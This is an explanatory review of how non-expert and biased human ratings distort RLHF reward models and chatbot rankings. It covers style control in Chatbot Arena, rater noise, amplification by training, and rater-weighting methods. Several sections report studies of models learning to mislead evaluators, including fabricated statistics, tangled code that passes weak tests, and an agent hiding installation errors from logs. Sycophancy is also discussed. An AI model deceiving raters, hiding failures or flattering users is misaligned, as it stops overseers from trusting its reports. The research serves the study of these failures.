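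The crowdworkers had one advantage over users because the answers they rated were not flattering them. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) describes experiments in which people who talked to flattering chatbots rated the flattering answers as better and trusted those models more. People who vote on replies to their own questions are presumably more exposed to this effect than paid raters reading a stranger's conversation.

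Sharma and colleagues tested whether people also favour flattery in real preference data, using 15,000 comparisons from a dataset Anthropic had used for training. GPT-4 labelled how the two answers in each pair differed on 23 features, such as which was funnier, more authoritative or closer to the user's beliefs. They then estimated how each feature changed an answer's chance of being preferred, with the others held fixed. No single feature changed it by more than about 6 percentage points. Matching the user's beliefs consistently had one of the largest effects, though an authoritative tone sometimes had a larger one. People also favoured answers GPT-4 had labelled more truthful.

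*From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) re-examines that dataset and two others, taking into account whether the user's claim deserved agreement. Preferred answers were somewhat more validating on average, but ties were common, and the largest differences often came where agreeing was appropriate. A rater who prefers agreement when the user is right is rating well. The worrying cases, where the user is wrong and the rater doesn't know it, seem to make up less of the data than the 2023 result might suggest.

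### Taking style out of Chatbot Arena's rankings

Chatbot Arena's operators have tried to remove the effect of style from their rankings, as LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) explains. The ordinary ranking applies the Bradley-Terry formula to whole models instead of single answers, so each model has a strength β and A beats B with probability σ(β_A − β_B). Style control adds the visible differences between the two answers to this formula.

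For each contest, the researchers first calculate how much longer one answer is than the other, in proportion to their combined length:

(length_A − length_B) / (length_A + length_B)

Lengths of 520 and 500 tokens (words or pieces of words) give about 0.02, while 40 and 20 tokens give 0.33, although the difference is 20 tokens in both cases. The researchers do the same for the number of headers, lists and pieces of bold text, and put all four differences on a common scale. The prediction then becomes:

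P(A beats B) = σ(β_A − β_B + γ₁z₁ + γ₂z₂ + γ₃z₃ + γ₄z₄)

Each z is one of the style differences, and each γ is a weight for how much voters respond to it. The computer chooses the strengths and weights together to fit the votes as closely as possible. It can separate strength from style because the same model sometimes writes more than its opponent and sometimes less. If a model wins more often when it writes more, the extra wins can be attributed to length. The new ranking uses only the strengths, as if both answers had the same length and layout.

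Length had a weight of 0.249, far above the weights for lists (0.031), headers (0.024) and bold text (0.019). If two models are equally strong, an answer one unit longer on the common scale would win about 56 percent of the time. Formatting had larger weights when the researchers left length out, probably because long answers tend to contain more lists and headers.

GPT-4o-mini fell from 6th to 11th and Grok-2-mini from 6th to 18th, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose from 6th to 4th and Claude 3 Opus from 16th to 10th. ChatGPT-4o-latest stayed first.

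In 2025 LMArena added emoji and emotional tone to the formula. *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* reports that Grok-3 and an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick dropped in the rankings, while the plainer Claude 3.7 rose. The weight for length was 0.238, almost the same as a year earlier.

Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) found a similar pattern on the company's own chat platform. An answer won 67 percent of the time when it was 2,000 tokens longer than the other answer, and 20 percent when it was 2,000 tokens shorter. Controlling for style moved Gemini 2.5 Pro from 1st to 4th in the ranking. Users also tended to prefer answers that took longer to load, perhaps because they saw the delay as a sign of careful thinking. Slower models may also reason more, so the preference could have some basis.

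### Citations as decoration

Citations show a rater who doesn't know the subject where to check a claim, but a rater who never opens them sees only that they are there. On a site where people compare chatbots that can search the web, *Search Arena* (2025) found that users rewarded citations that didn't support the claim (weight 0.27) almost as much as citations that did (0.29). *News Source Citing Patterns in AI Search Systems* (2025) found no strong preference for news outlets with better quality ratings.

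People who vote on answers about scientific literature may be more careful, but the results conflict. In *SciArena* (2025), voters favoured citations that matched the claims, and answer length had a weight of only 0.141, compared with 0.33 in *Search Arena*. But *OmniScientist* (2025) reports that the number of citations had an "almost decisive" effect on votes for literature reviews on a similar site. Answers that discussed a few well-chosen papers often lost to answers that listed many.

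*On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026) suggests that voters can judge citations by more than their number. In a dataset of answers to research questions, people preferred a wider variety of citations but fewer in total. They also penalised answers whose citations didn't match the reference list, a mismatch anyone can spot without knowing the field. Longer answers still had an advantage, with an estimated effect of 21.4 percent on the win rate.

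### When appearances are a fair guide

Appearance is sometimes a useful guide to quality. LMSYS gives the example of an answer to a reasoning problem that is long because it shows every step. In such a case, style control would take away credit that the model had earned. In the experiment by Hosking and colleagues, the answers in complex language contained fewer factual errors than the simple ones, so a rater who trusted technical vocabulary would have done slightly better.

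The same experiment shows how badly a cue can mislead, since the authoritative answers contained more errors than the cautious ones. Wu and Aji also varied length and accuracy separately, and their crowd rated long answers with major errors above short correct ones. Length may be a reasonable guess when a rater has nothing else to go on, but a developer can count words without paying anyone, so a rater who chooses by length adds no information.

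### Whether experts are swayed too

These weaknesses are not limited to non-experts. Scale AI's users clearly preferred long, well-formatted answers, even though 89 percent had a college degree and 57 percent had an advanced or professional one.

Both groups in Wu and Aji's study judged the same kinds of answer. Averaged over the six types of content, the long version's rating was about 93 points higher than the short one's with the crowd and 154 points higher with the master's graduates. Wu and Aji nevertheless call the graduates the least biased towards length, based on how often each group chose the longer answer. The crowd's gap may be smaller because its votes were closer to random, which pulls all its ratings towards 1000 and makes every preference look weaker. The graduates' ratings also rest on only 200 comparisons, so I wouldn't read much into the exact difference between the groups.

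Both groups liked longer answers. The clear difference between them was that the master's graduates took off four times as many points for major mistakes. On this evidence, hiring better-qualified raters would not remove the preference for length, but it would make accuracy count for more.

How far this applies to specialist work is uncertain. Wu and Aji left out mathematics and coding because those answers take extra effort to judge, and their better-qualified raters were not specialists in the subjects they rated. A closer test would have both generalists and specialists rate the same set of proofs or diagnoses, and would vary length and errors separately.

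## What does a model learn from mistaken ratings?

The harm from a wrong rating depends largely on whether other raters make the same mistake. Errors in different directions tend to cancel out, but when many raters err in the same direction, the reward model learns the error as if it were a real preference.

### Random and systematic error

Suppose many experts compare a correct answer with a polished but wrong one. They choose the correct answer 90 percent of the time and slip up on the rest. Running the Bradley-Terry formula backwards gives the difference between the two rewards, or reward gap, from the share p of votes for the correct answer:

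r_correct − r_wrong = ln(p / (1 − p))

For the experts, the gap is ln(0.9/0.1) = ln 9, or about 2.2.

Suppose that raters don't know the subject in half of the comparisons and guess at random in those. The correct answer's share of the votes falls to 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 70 percent, and the gap shrinks to about 0.85, but the correct answer still has the higher reward. Even if raters guessed in nine comparisons out of ten, the correct answer would get 54 percent of the votes, and with enough votes the reward model would still learn the right order.

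Raters who favour polish have a different effect, because they can give the wrong answer the higher reward. Suppose a quarter of the votes come from experts, and the rest come from people who pick the correct answer only one time in six. The correct answer's share of the votes is then 35 percent, and its reward minus the wrong answer's is ln(0.35/0.65), or about −0.6. Collecting more votes doesn't correct the order, because it only narrows the likely range around 35 percent. With 100 votes, the correct answer's share would usually land between about 26 and 44 percent, and with 10,000 it would usually land between 34 and 36.

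Developers rarely collect thousands of votes on one pair of answers. They often collect only one, so the reward model has to find patterns across many different pairs. Random votes create no pattern, but guesses by raters who cannot check an answer are seldom that harmless, because these raters tend to favor answers with features such as headings or a confident tone. The reward model can learn that preference and apply it to questions that no rater has seen.

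### Corrupting the labels on purpose

Researchers have measured the effect of random error by adding known amounts of it to training data. Gao, Alon and Metzler (2024), in *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models*, used a large reward model to pick the better answer in pairs of summaries and pairs of chatbot replies. They treated its choices as correct, then made between 5 and 50 percent of them wrong. They trained a smaller model on these comparisons with direct preference optimisation (DPO), a method that learns from the comparisons without a separate reward model. They then measured how often the large reward model scored the smaller model's answers higher than the ones the smaller model gave before this training.

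When fewer than 30 percent of the verdicts were wrong, another 10 points of error lowered the win rate by less than 10 points. Above 40 percent, the same increase could lower it by 20 to 30 points. Training still helped slightly when 45 percent of the verdicts were wrong, but it made the model worse at 50 percent, where the verdicts carried no information.

Gao and colleagues tested three kinds of error. They reversed verdicts at random, made errors more likely when two answers were close in quality, and added random error to each answer's score. Because all three did about the same harm, the researchers concluded that the amount of error matters more than its type. But none of the three consistently favoured one sort of answer, so the conclusion doesn't cover errors that arise because raters share a preference for polished answers.

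By one estimate, 19 to 37 percent of crowdworkers' preferences are mistaken. If those mistakes were random, training would be less effective but would still work.

Other experiments also show that reward models tolerate a lot of random error. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) replaced some training labels with arbitrary ones and tested the reward models on RewardBench, a set of comparisons with agreed answers. The average score was 0.843 with clean labels, 0.804 with a quarter of them arbitrary and 0.757 with half arbitrary, a case similar to the earlier example of raters who toss a coin in half of their comparisons. With only arbitrary labels, the score was 0.532, close to chance.

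*Towards Data-Centric RLHF* (2024) found that reward models became less confident as the number of reversed labels rose, even while their accuracy held up. We would expect this from the coin-toss example, where the gap shrinks from 2.2 to 0.85 but the correct answer still scores higher.

In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) measured how quickly the gap shrinks by training two reward models, one about 23 times the size of the other, on Anthropic's preference data with up to half of the labels reversed. The smaller model's average gap halved when 16 percent of the labels were wrong, and the larger model's halved at 33 percent. Accuracy hardly changed at first. With 10 percent of the labels wrong, the smaller model's accuracy fell by 0.9 percentage points, which few developers would notice.

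Which labels are wrong also matters. Wu reversed 30 percent of the labels, choosing either the pairs with the largest gaps or those with the smallest. Reversing the clear cases left much of the signal intact, but reversing the close ones nearly destroyed it. This is worrying for specialist subjects, where non-experts are most likely to go wrong on close calls. However, Wu reversed the label on every one of those close pairs, while a rater who guesses would get about half of them right, so the test exaggerates the effect of guessing.

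Mistakes on clear cases are also easier to correct, because they conflict with much of the other data. *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) found in simulations that software could detect nearly all reversed labels when the right choice was obvious, but that no method could undo errors on close calls.

### How training magnifies a shared error

A reward model that slightly prefers wrong answers can produce a chatbot that gives them nearly all the time. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, set out the mathematics. In RLHF, the developer also penalises the chatbot for straying too far from its earlier behaviour. In the ideal case, the chance that it gives answer y to prompt x becomes:

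P_new(y | x) = P_old(y | x) × e^(β·r(x, y)) / Z

Here r is the reward, Z is a constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1, and β sets how hard the developer pushes for reward. A larger β lets the chatbot move further from its old behaviour.

Take a chatbot that gives the polished wrong answer 20 percent of the time and the correct one otherwise. Training multiplies the odds of the wrong answer by e^(−β × gap). With the three reward gaps from above, this gives:

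| Raters | Votes for the correct answer | Reward gap | Wrong answers at β = 1 | Wrong answers at β = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 90% | 2.2 | 2.7% | almost 0% |
| Coin toss in half of comparisons | 70% | 0.85 | 9.7% | 0.4% |
| Raters who favour polish | 35% | −0.6 | 32% | 85% |

Optimizing the chatbot more strongly for the reward makes up for random rating errors, because the reward still favors better answers on average, but it makes the chatbot worse when the raters share a bias.

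Training can also go wrong when raters are usually right. Suppose 80 percent of a chatbot's answers are correct and have a reward of 1. Most wrong answers have a reward of 0, but 1 percent of all answers are wrong, very well presented and have a reward of 3. At β = 1, the share of wrong answers falls from 20 percent to about 15, so training seems to be working. At β = 5, more than 99 percent of answers are the well-presented wrong ones. Shapira and colleagues point out that rare answers with very high rewards can reverse the effect of training. A reward model that scores typical answers correctly can therefore still do great harm if it greatly overrates a few wrong ones.

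The same thing happens without further training when a developer has the chatbot write N answers and keeps the one with the highest reward, which is called best-of-N. If 20 percent of the chatbot's answers are polished errors and these always score highest, the top-scoring answer will be an error 59 percent of the time when N is four and 97 percent of the time when N is 16. In practice, polished errors don't always outscore other answers, but a larger N still gives the chatbot more chances to produce an answer the raters would have overrated.

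Shapira and colleagues studied chatbots that agree with a user's false belief, but their main theorem covers any measurable feature of an answer. Training makes a feature more common when answers with it tend to have a larger weight e^(β·r). The change is small if the chatbot hardly ever produces such answers before training. In their experiments, rewards that favoured agreement were common and changed behaviour in every set-up.

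Real training only approximates the ideal result these formulas describe. Developers can also stop training early, or collect new ratings after the chatbot changes. The new ratings correct the reward model only if the raters can see what is wrong with the new answers.

### Training that made wrong answers more convincing

In the best-known experiment on this problem, *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) used real people as judges. They trained small language models on two tasks whose answers could be checked independently.

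In the reading task, the model chose between two answers to a question about a passage and wrote an argument for its choice. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens. In the programming task, it wrote a Python program, which counted as correct only if it passed all the benchmark's tests for that problem, 34 on average.

The evaluators were better qualified than many paid raters. For the reading task, the researchers hired 35 native English speakers, mostly teachers, writers, editors and college students, and gave them three minutes per question with the passage in front of them. For the programming task, they hired ten students of computer science or electronic engineering with experience in Python, who had ten minutes and could write and run their own tests. They had dropped people who did badly or carelessly in a trial round, and they paid extra for correct judgements.

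The researchers used three kinds of reward to imitate human judgement. For the reading task, they used one reward model trained on people's verdicts on similar arguments and another trained on Chatbot Arena votes. For programming, there were too few human ratings to train a reward model. In a pilot, people usually wrote two or three simple tests, so the researchers rewarded programs that passed the benchmark's two easiest tests.

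After training, the models were hardly more accurate in any of the three versions, but the evaluators approved of their answers more often:

| Task and source of reward | Change in approval | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong answers they accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, verdicts on similar arguments | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena votes | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
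| Programming, two easy tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The evaluators' error rate in the first row is higher than the 50 percent they would have got by guessing at random. They did not put in less effort after the model was trained. Readers still used the full three minutes, and programmers spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests for them.

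Before training, the reading model sometimes began by defending one answer and ended by defending the other. After training, its errors were harder to catch because its arguments were more consistent and its invented evidence was more convincing. In one case, it made up statistics about the economic benefits of free access to research, and the evaluator accepted the wrong answer because of them.

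The programs became more tangled, so the students had to rely on their own tests instead of reading the code. One faulty program passed every test its evaluator wrote but only 27 percent of the benchmark's tests. The untrained model's attempt at the same problem passed 58 percent of the benchmark's tests and was much easier to recognise as wrong.

As a control, Wen and colleagues trained the models on actual correctness. Accuracy rose, and evaluators' acceptance of wrong answers increased much less. This suggests that the main cause was the imitation of human judgement rather than RLHF itself.

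The evaluators' main handicap was a lack of time. Raters with less knowledge and the same deadline would probably have done no better, but the experiment didn't compare experts with non-experts.

### Doubts about the experiment

A later attempt to reproduce the reading result found serious problems with the set-up. Lukas Fluri, Aaryan Chandna, Micah Carroll and other researchers report in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'* (ICLR Blogposts) that the code cut each passage down to its opening. They estimate that about 87 percent of the shortened passages lacked the information needed to answer the question. The reward model received no passage, so it could not check whether an argument matched the text. When the team reran the original code, the trained model chose the same letter about 98 percent of the time, whatever the question.

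They then gave the full passages to both the reward model and a newer model, Llama 3.1, and had Llama reason before answering. Llama's accuracy rose from 49 to 72 percent. In the original set-up, accuracy had stayed around 50 percent while the reward went up.

The critics blame the original result on the cut passages and the missing text. When they reintroduced both faults while keeping the newer model and prompts, accuracy stayed close to chance, as expected, but no longer fell as the reward rose. The choice of model or the wording of the prompts must therefore also have contributed to the original result. The critics reran only one of the three versions and did not repeat the tests with human evaluators.

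The programming result holds up better. The experiment's code cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited the length of the programs, which may have encouraged the model to write dense programs. But the critics did not retrain this model, and they write in *Do Language Models Really Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF?*, the version of their critique on the forum LessWrong, that they would be somewhat surprised if these faults explained most of the effect.

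That version also includes a reply from Wen's team. They say the flaws in the reward models were intentional, because people with limited time cannot check a long passage either, and that many developers' training software also shortens texts. The first defence is reasonable for the reward model, but it does not justify making the model in training answer questions about text it could not see. That model could then earn more reward almost only by being persuasive. The original paper also described its set-up as standard RLHF and did not mention the missing text.

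Together, the reading experiments suggest a narrower conclusion than the paper's title does. A judge who cannot check the answers may teach a model to be persuasive, especially if the model has no way to find the correct answer. The same kind of training can make the model more accurate when the judge has the necessary information and the model can find the correct answer. Someone who rates a cardiology answer without knowing any cardiology is closer to the first judge, although a modern chatbot can often give the correct answer.

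### Raters who see only part of the work

In *When Your AIs Deceive You*, Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) analyse a related problem, in which the rater sees only part of what the AI did. In their main example, an AI assistant installs software on a user's computer and the rater reads a log of the results. If an installation fails, an error message appears in the log unless the assistant adds a short instruction that discards error messages.

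A rater who sees nothing in the log about the second program has to guess what happened. The assistant may never have tried to install it, or it may have tried, failed and hidden the error message. Suppose the rater would score an attempt with a visible error at −5, no attempt at 0 and a hidden failure at −6. If he thinks there is a 10 percent chance of a hidden failure, he will score the silent log at 0.1 × (−6) = −0.6. This is higher than −5, so his ratings reward the assistant for hiding the failure. With these numbers, hiding a failure scores better than showing it unless he thinks a hidden failure is at least 83 percent likely.

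Lang and colleagues call this deceptive inflation. The AI earns a higher rating by making the rater overestimate its work more than he would overestimate the best possible work. A rater who is too suspicious causes a different problem, which they call overjustification. If he takes the lack of output in a log to mean that nothing happened, the AI learns to print pages of detail that he would rather not read. This corrects his low opinion of the work, but the AI does a worse job overall.

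They prove that at least one of these problems must occur whenever RLHF settles on behaviour that is not the best, provided that the best behaviour does not also get the top rating. The proof assumes unlimited comparisons, a rater who chooses according to what he believes happened, and no randomness in what he sees. None of these assumptions quite holds in practice, but more ratings would not solve the problem, because every rater sees the same incomplete log.

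The theorem does not apply directly to a generalist reading a specialist answer, because he sees all the words. But Lang and colleagues note that a rater can also miss a false claim because he doesn't understand what he sees. A rater who can't tell whether a proof has skipped a necessary step is in much the same position as one looking at a log with no output. If he trusts the writer, he won't penalize gaps, but if he doesn't, he may reward long working that an expert would find unnecessary.

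One possible remedy is to give the training software an accurate description of what the rater believes. In four small tests with a simulated rater, standard training missed the best behaviour every time, while training that accounted for the rater's beliefs found it in three. The researchers attributed one of those successes to luck. Nobody has such a description for real raters, whose beliefs also differ.

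A more practical idea is to collect ratings after the results are visible. *RLHS* (2025) compared models trained on immediate feedback with models trained on feedback given after a simulation of what happened next. The models trained on the later feedback did better on every measure in tests outside the area they had trained on. A shopper can rate advice more fairly after finding out whether the product has the promised feature, and a user might rate code more fairly after running it for a month. Waiting for results would be far harder with advice about a disease that develops slowly.

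### Why developers may not notice

Developers usually check a reward model by setting some ratings aside and testing whether it predicts them. This test doesn't reveal errors that the raters share. If raters choose a polished wrong answer over a correct one 65 percent of the time, a reward model that always favours the polished answer predicts 65 percent of those ratings, while one that always favours the correct answer predicts only 35 percent. The developer would then discard the model that favours correct answers.

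Scores during training can be just as misleading. Wu had a chatbot write 64 answers to each of 200 prompts and used damaged reward models to pick the best. The model trained with half of its labels reversed chose answers that were no better than random picks, according to a reward model trained on clean labels. Its own scores for the chosen answers still rose as it had more answers to choose from, because the highest of 64 scores is usually higher than the highest of four, even if the scores are unrelated to quality.

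Asking raters to explain their choices may not help much. Wu also had 50 people compare pairs of answers and give their reasons on the next page. In 200 cases, that page showed them the answer they had rejected and told them they had chosen it. They didn't notice in 91 percent of those cases. One participant had picked an answer that traced Lucifer's title of "morning star" to the planet Venus. The next page showed the other answer, which claimed that Lucifer is a planet, and the participant praised it for its "specific and accurate information". The participants had no reason to expect a trick, and the page did not show both answers side by side. Even so, a sensible explanation is weak evidence that the rater had a good reason for the vote.

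Software can correct some mistakes after the rating is done. *RLTHF* (2025) reversed the human labels that a trained model disagreed with, which made up 25 percent of one public dataset and 20 percent of another. Models trained on the altered data improved more than models trained on the original. This suggests that the datasets contained many errors, and that at least some were scattered enough for a model to detect them from the rest of the data. But a model that has learned a bias the raters share would tend to keep the biased votes and flag the expert ones as mistakes. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) also notes that most correction methods assume errors are spread evenly, whereas people disagree more on complex or ambiguous prompts, which are probably common in specialist fields.

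### When ratings only measure a product

If a company uses ratings only to compare versions of a chatbot, the most it can lose from a wrong choice is the difference in quality between the version it picked and the best one available.

Random guessing mainly increases the number of ratings needed to tell which version is better. If knowledgeable raters would prefer the better version 60 percent of the time, about 100 comparisons are enough to put its expected share two standard errors above an even split. If half of the votes are random guesses, the better version's expected share drops to 55 percent. That halves its lead over an even split, so the company needs four times as many comparisons, or about 400.

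If raters share a bias, the company can pick the wrong version however many ratings it buys. In the programming experiment by Wen and colleagues, students approved the trained model's programs 14.3 percentage points more often, although the programs were hardly more likely to be correct. A company relying on those votes would have released the trained version and announced an improvement, when training had mainly made the mistakes harder to find.

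Repeatedly choosing between model versions can also resemble training. A company that tests many versions and always keeps the raters' favourite is applying best-of-N to whole models instead of single answers. The effect is slower because the company tests far fewer versions than a training run produces answers, but over time the surviving versions will increasingly suit the raters' weaknesses.

OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o in April 2025 because the model flattered users excessively, according to *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026). Shapira and colleagues say that reports blamed the use of short-term preference signals in training. Any tests OpenAI ran beforehand did not stop the release. The critics writing in ICLR Blogposts attribute such failures in real products to feedback from users, not paid raters, so this is not a case of non-experts misjudging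 specialist answers.

OpenAI could withdraw that update because it still had the earlier version. A company that discovers its raters were biased can likewise have specialists judge the same answers and reverse its choice. If it has trained a model on those ratings, it also has to replace the reward model and repeat the training.

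## Can many non-experts replace one expert?

A company that doubts its raters can have several people judge each answer and go with the majority. This can work very well, but it can also turn unreliable individual judgments into a majority verdict that is almost certain to be wrong.

### The jury theorem

The case for majority votes goes back to the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician who in 1785 studied how often juries and assemblies reach the right verdict. His jury theorem concerns an odd number n of people who vote on a question with two possible answers. Each person is right with the same probability p, and nobody's errors are linked to anybody else's. The chance that the majority is right is then

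P(majority right) = Σ C(n, k) × p^k × (1 − p)^(n − k), with k running from (n + 1)/2 to n

C(n, k) is the number of ways to pick k people out of n, so the formula adds up the chances of every split in which more than half are right. If five raters are each right 60 percent of the time, the chance of a 3–2 split for the correct answer is 34.6 percent, of a 4–1 split 25.9 percent, and of a unanimous correct vote 7.8 percent. The majority is therefore right about 68 percent of the time.

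If p is above one half, the majority becomes more reliable as the group grows, and its chance of being right approaches 100 percent. If p is below one half, its chance approaches zero. The last column of this table shows a third case, in which raters are right 80 percent of the time on half the questions and 40 percent on the other half:

| Raters | Right 60% of the time | Right 40% of the time | Right 80% on half the questions, 40% on the rest |
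|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 40% | 60% |
| 5 | 68% | 32% | 63% |
| 25 | 85% | 15% | 58% |
| 101 | 98% | 2% | 51% |

The raters in the first and last columns have the same average accuracy, but a majority of 25 does much better than one rater in the first column and slightly worse in the last. On the easy half of the questions, the majority is soon right nearly every time and has little room to improve. On the hard half, it gets worse with every pair of raters added. A company that knew only that its raters averaged 60 percent would expect a majority of 25 to reach 85 percent.

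An accuracy of 40 percent, worse than tossing a coin, is plausible because raters are right less than half the time when the wrong answer looks better to them. The dice answer of 67 percent looks better to anyone who has forgotten why the chances don't add. In the disputed reading experiment by Wen and colleagues, evaluators were right 41.5 percent of the time after the model's training.

Even where pooling non-experts' ratings works, it can take many people. To match one expert who is right 90 percent of the time, a company needs nine independent raters who are right 70 percent of the time, or about 40 who are right 60 percent of the time. At $16 an hour each, 40 raters cost $640 an hour, far more than most specialists.

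Real raters aren't independent either. Several may consult the same web page or share a liking for long answers. If any two raters' errors have a correlation of ρ, averaging n of them removes random error only as well as a smaller number of independent raters would:

n_effective = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

With a correlation of 0.2, 25 raters are worth about four independent ones, and no number of raters is worth more than five.

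### Four amateurs for one expert

The best-known evidence for pooling non-experts' labels comes from simple language tasks. In *Cheap and Fast — But is it Good?*, Snow, O'Connor and colleagues (2008) collected ten labels for each item from workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for small payments. They compared these with existing expert labels.

In one task, workers read 100 news headlines and scored each for six emotions and for how positive or negative it was. The 7,000 labels cost $2 in total. A single expert's scores had an average correlation of 0.603 with the other experts' scores, and averaging four workers' scores gave a correlation of 0.613 with the experts'. Matching one expert took two workers for anger, disgust and sadness, seven for joy and nine for surprise. For fear, even ten workers fell slightly short.

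The other tasks had more definite answers. In one, workers judged whether one statement followed from another, such as "Oil prices drop" from "Crude Oil Prices Slump". The majority vote of ten workers matched the official answer 89.7 percent of the time, while experts in earlier studies had agreed with each other on 91 to 96 percent of such items. In another task, workers decided whether "president" meant the head of a company, of the United States or of another country, and the majority differed from the official answer in only one of 177 cases. In that case, the official label wrongly identified the Egyptian president as the head of a company, and workers had voted nine to one against it.

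These results are sound, but Snow and colleagues deliberately picked tasks that seemed natural for non-experts. Any fluent reader can tell whether one sentence follows from another, so a typical worker is right well over half the time and, by the jury theorem, a majority vote is right more often still. The headline task doesn't really have correct answers. Experts agreed with each other only moderately on it, and averaging several people's scores smooths out personal quirks that remain in a single expert's scores.

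Pooling votes helped the crowd less in Wu and Aji's experiment with planted errors, where the combined votes of 377 people still ranked long answers with major mistakes above short correct ones.

### Giving better raters more weight

A simple majority counts every vote equally, which wastes what a company knows about its raters. If a rater is right with probability a, and errors are independent, the best weight for the vote is

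weight = ln(a / (1 − a))

A rater who is right 90 percent of the time gets a weight of 2.2, and one who is right 60 percent of the time gets 0.41. The better rater therefore outvotes five raters who are right 60 percent of the time. Someone who guesses gets a weight of zero, and someone who is usually wrong gets a negative weight, so their vote counts toward the opposite answer.

Snow and colleagues estimated each worker's accuracy by comparing a sample of the worker's labels with the experts', then weighted the workers' votes by accuracy. On average, weighted voting was 4.0 percentage points more accurate than a simple majority on a task about whether one sentence follows from another, and 3.4 points more accurate on a task about the order of events.

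The statisticians Philip Dawid and Allan Skene had published a way to estimate these weights without any expert answers in 1979. It alternates between guessing the right answers from the raters and judging the raters by those guesses:

1. Take the majority vote on each item as a provisional answer.
2. Compare each rater with the provisional answers, and work out how often the rater gives each verdict when the answer is right and when it is wrong.
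3. Use these rates to weight the votes, and calculate a new probability that each answer is right.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 with the new probabilities until they stop changing.

Suppose that three people from a large pool have judged an answer. Ana says it is wrong, while Ben and Carl say it is right. Across all their other work, Ana has matched the provisional answers 95 percent of the time and the two men 60 percent each. If right and wrong were equally likely to begin with, the odds that Ana is correct are

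(0.95/0.05) / ((0.6/0.4) × (0.6/0.4)) = 19 / 2.25 ≈ 8.4 to 1

That is a probability of about 89 percent, so the method overrules the majority. In the next round, Ana's rating goes up a little and the others' go down.

Step 2 keeps two rates for each rater because approval and rejection can carry different amounts of information. In the study by Shekar and colleagues, lay readers called 95 percent of the more accurate medical answers valid, and 87 percent of the less accurate ones. An approval from such a reader has a weight of ln(0.95/0.87), or about 0.09, and a rejection has a weight of ln(0.05/0.13), or about −0.96, so a rejection counts more than ten times as much.

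### When most raters share a misconception

The method's weak point is its starting guess. Suppose ten people judge a set of probability answers, and eight of them wrongly believe that the chances of separate rolls add up. The provisional answers, which follow the majority, are then wrong. In step 2, the eight look perfectly reliable and the two who understand probability look wrong every time. Step 3 gives those two negative weights, so their correct votes count as further evidence for the wrong answers.

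The votes alone can't show whether most raters are reliable. Eight reliable raters and two unreliable ones would produce the same pattern of votes as two reliable raters and eight unreliable ones would if the right answers were reversed.

A misconception that affects only some questions also does harm. If it determines the provisional answers to a fifth of the items and everyone gets the rest right, the two people who understand probability match the provisional answers 80 percent of the time. They look like the least reliable people in the group, so the method gives their answers less weight on every other subject.

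Finding out which side is right requires outside information, usually a set of test questions whose answers an expert has verified. Where the answers are clear, a short test is enough to separate most good raters from weak ones. With 20 questions and a pass mark of 16, about 5 percent of raters who are right 60 percent of the time would pass, and about 4 percent of those who are right 90 percent of the time would fail. But the company needs experts to write a separate test for each subject.

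Testing raters takes much longer when answers are close in quality. In *How Humans Help LLMs*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) calculated that on three of four public preference datasets, an expert would have to check between 100 and 500 of a rater's ratings to tell whether the rater always takes care or often guesses. They point out that a company checking that many ratings for each rater every week might as well have the experts do the rating.

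They propose showing raters some of the same comparisons twice. If a rater takes care on a share η of the tasks and tosses a coin on the rest, and a careful rater changes their mind with probability δ/2, the two verdicts match with probability

P(same verdict) = 1/2 + η(1 − δ)/2

A rater who never changes a considered opinion and takes care 80 percent of the time would repeat 90 percent of their verdicts. Measuring this consistency needs no expert, but it can't detect ignorance, because the model doesn't account for raters who are careful but wrong. Someone who wrongly adds the probabilities of dice rolls every time would get a perfect score. The broader score proposed in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) has the same limitation, because it also measures consistency. It adds a check on whether a rater's verdict stays the same when the options are reworded or reordered, and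 the paper proposes giving inconsistent raters less weight in training.

### Estimating who is reliable on what

Dawid and Skene's method gives each rater the same error rates on every item, but a nurse may be an excellent judge of drug questions and a poor one of Python code. Daniels-Koch and Freedman (2022), in *The Expertise Problem*, added this variation to the usual formula for preference comparisons. A rater prefers A to B with probability

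P(A preferred to B) = σ(β(A, B) × (r_A − r_B))

where β is the rater's expertise on that particular pair. A rater with β = 0 is guessing, β = 1 gives the usual formula, and a rater with a much higher β almost always picks the answer with the higher reward.

The reward gap implied by a vote depends on β, which measures how strongly quality affects raters' choices. If 60 percent of raters prefer A and β is 1, the gap is ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.4. If β is 0.2, the gap is about 2, because raters who mostly guess would favor A this often only if it were much better. A reward model that is given β can therefore recover a clear preference that random guessing would otherwise hide.

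Daniels-Koch and Freedman simulated four raters, each an expert on a different part of a task. A program learned from their comparisons to balance a pole on a cart or make a simulated figure walk. When a randomly chosen rater judged each pair, the program scored 396 for balancing and 259 for walking, averaged over five runs. When the rater with the most expertise on each pair judged it, the scores rose to 756 and 890. The balancing scores varied so much between runs that only the improvement in walking looks reliable.

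Some pairs had no expert because the two behaviours fell in different raters' areas. A chatbot answer about the tax treatment of a medical device might also lack an expert, since it spans two fields. Choosing pairs of similar behaviours, so that one rater could judge both, raised the walking score to 950 but lowered the balancing score to 580. Such pairs may also be less informative. A mixed strategy that also looked for pairs on which the reward model's predictions were uncertain scored 939 on walking and 794 on balancing.

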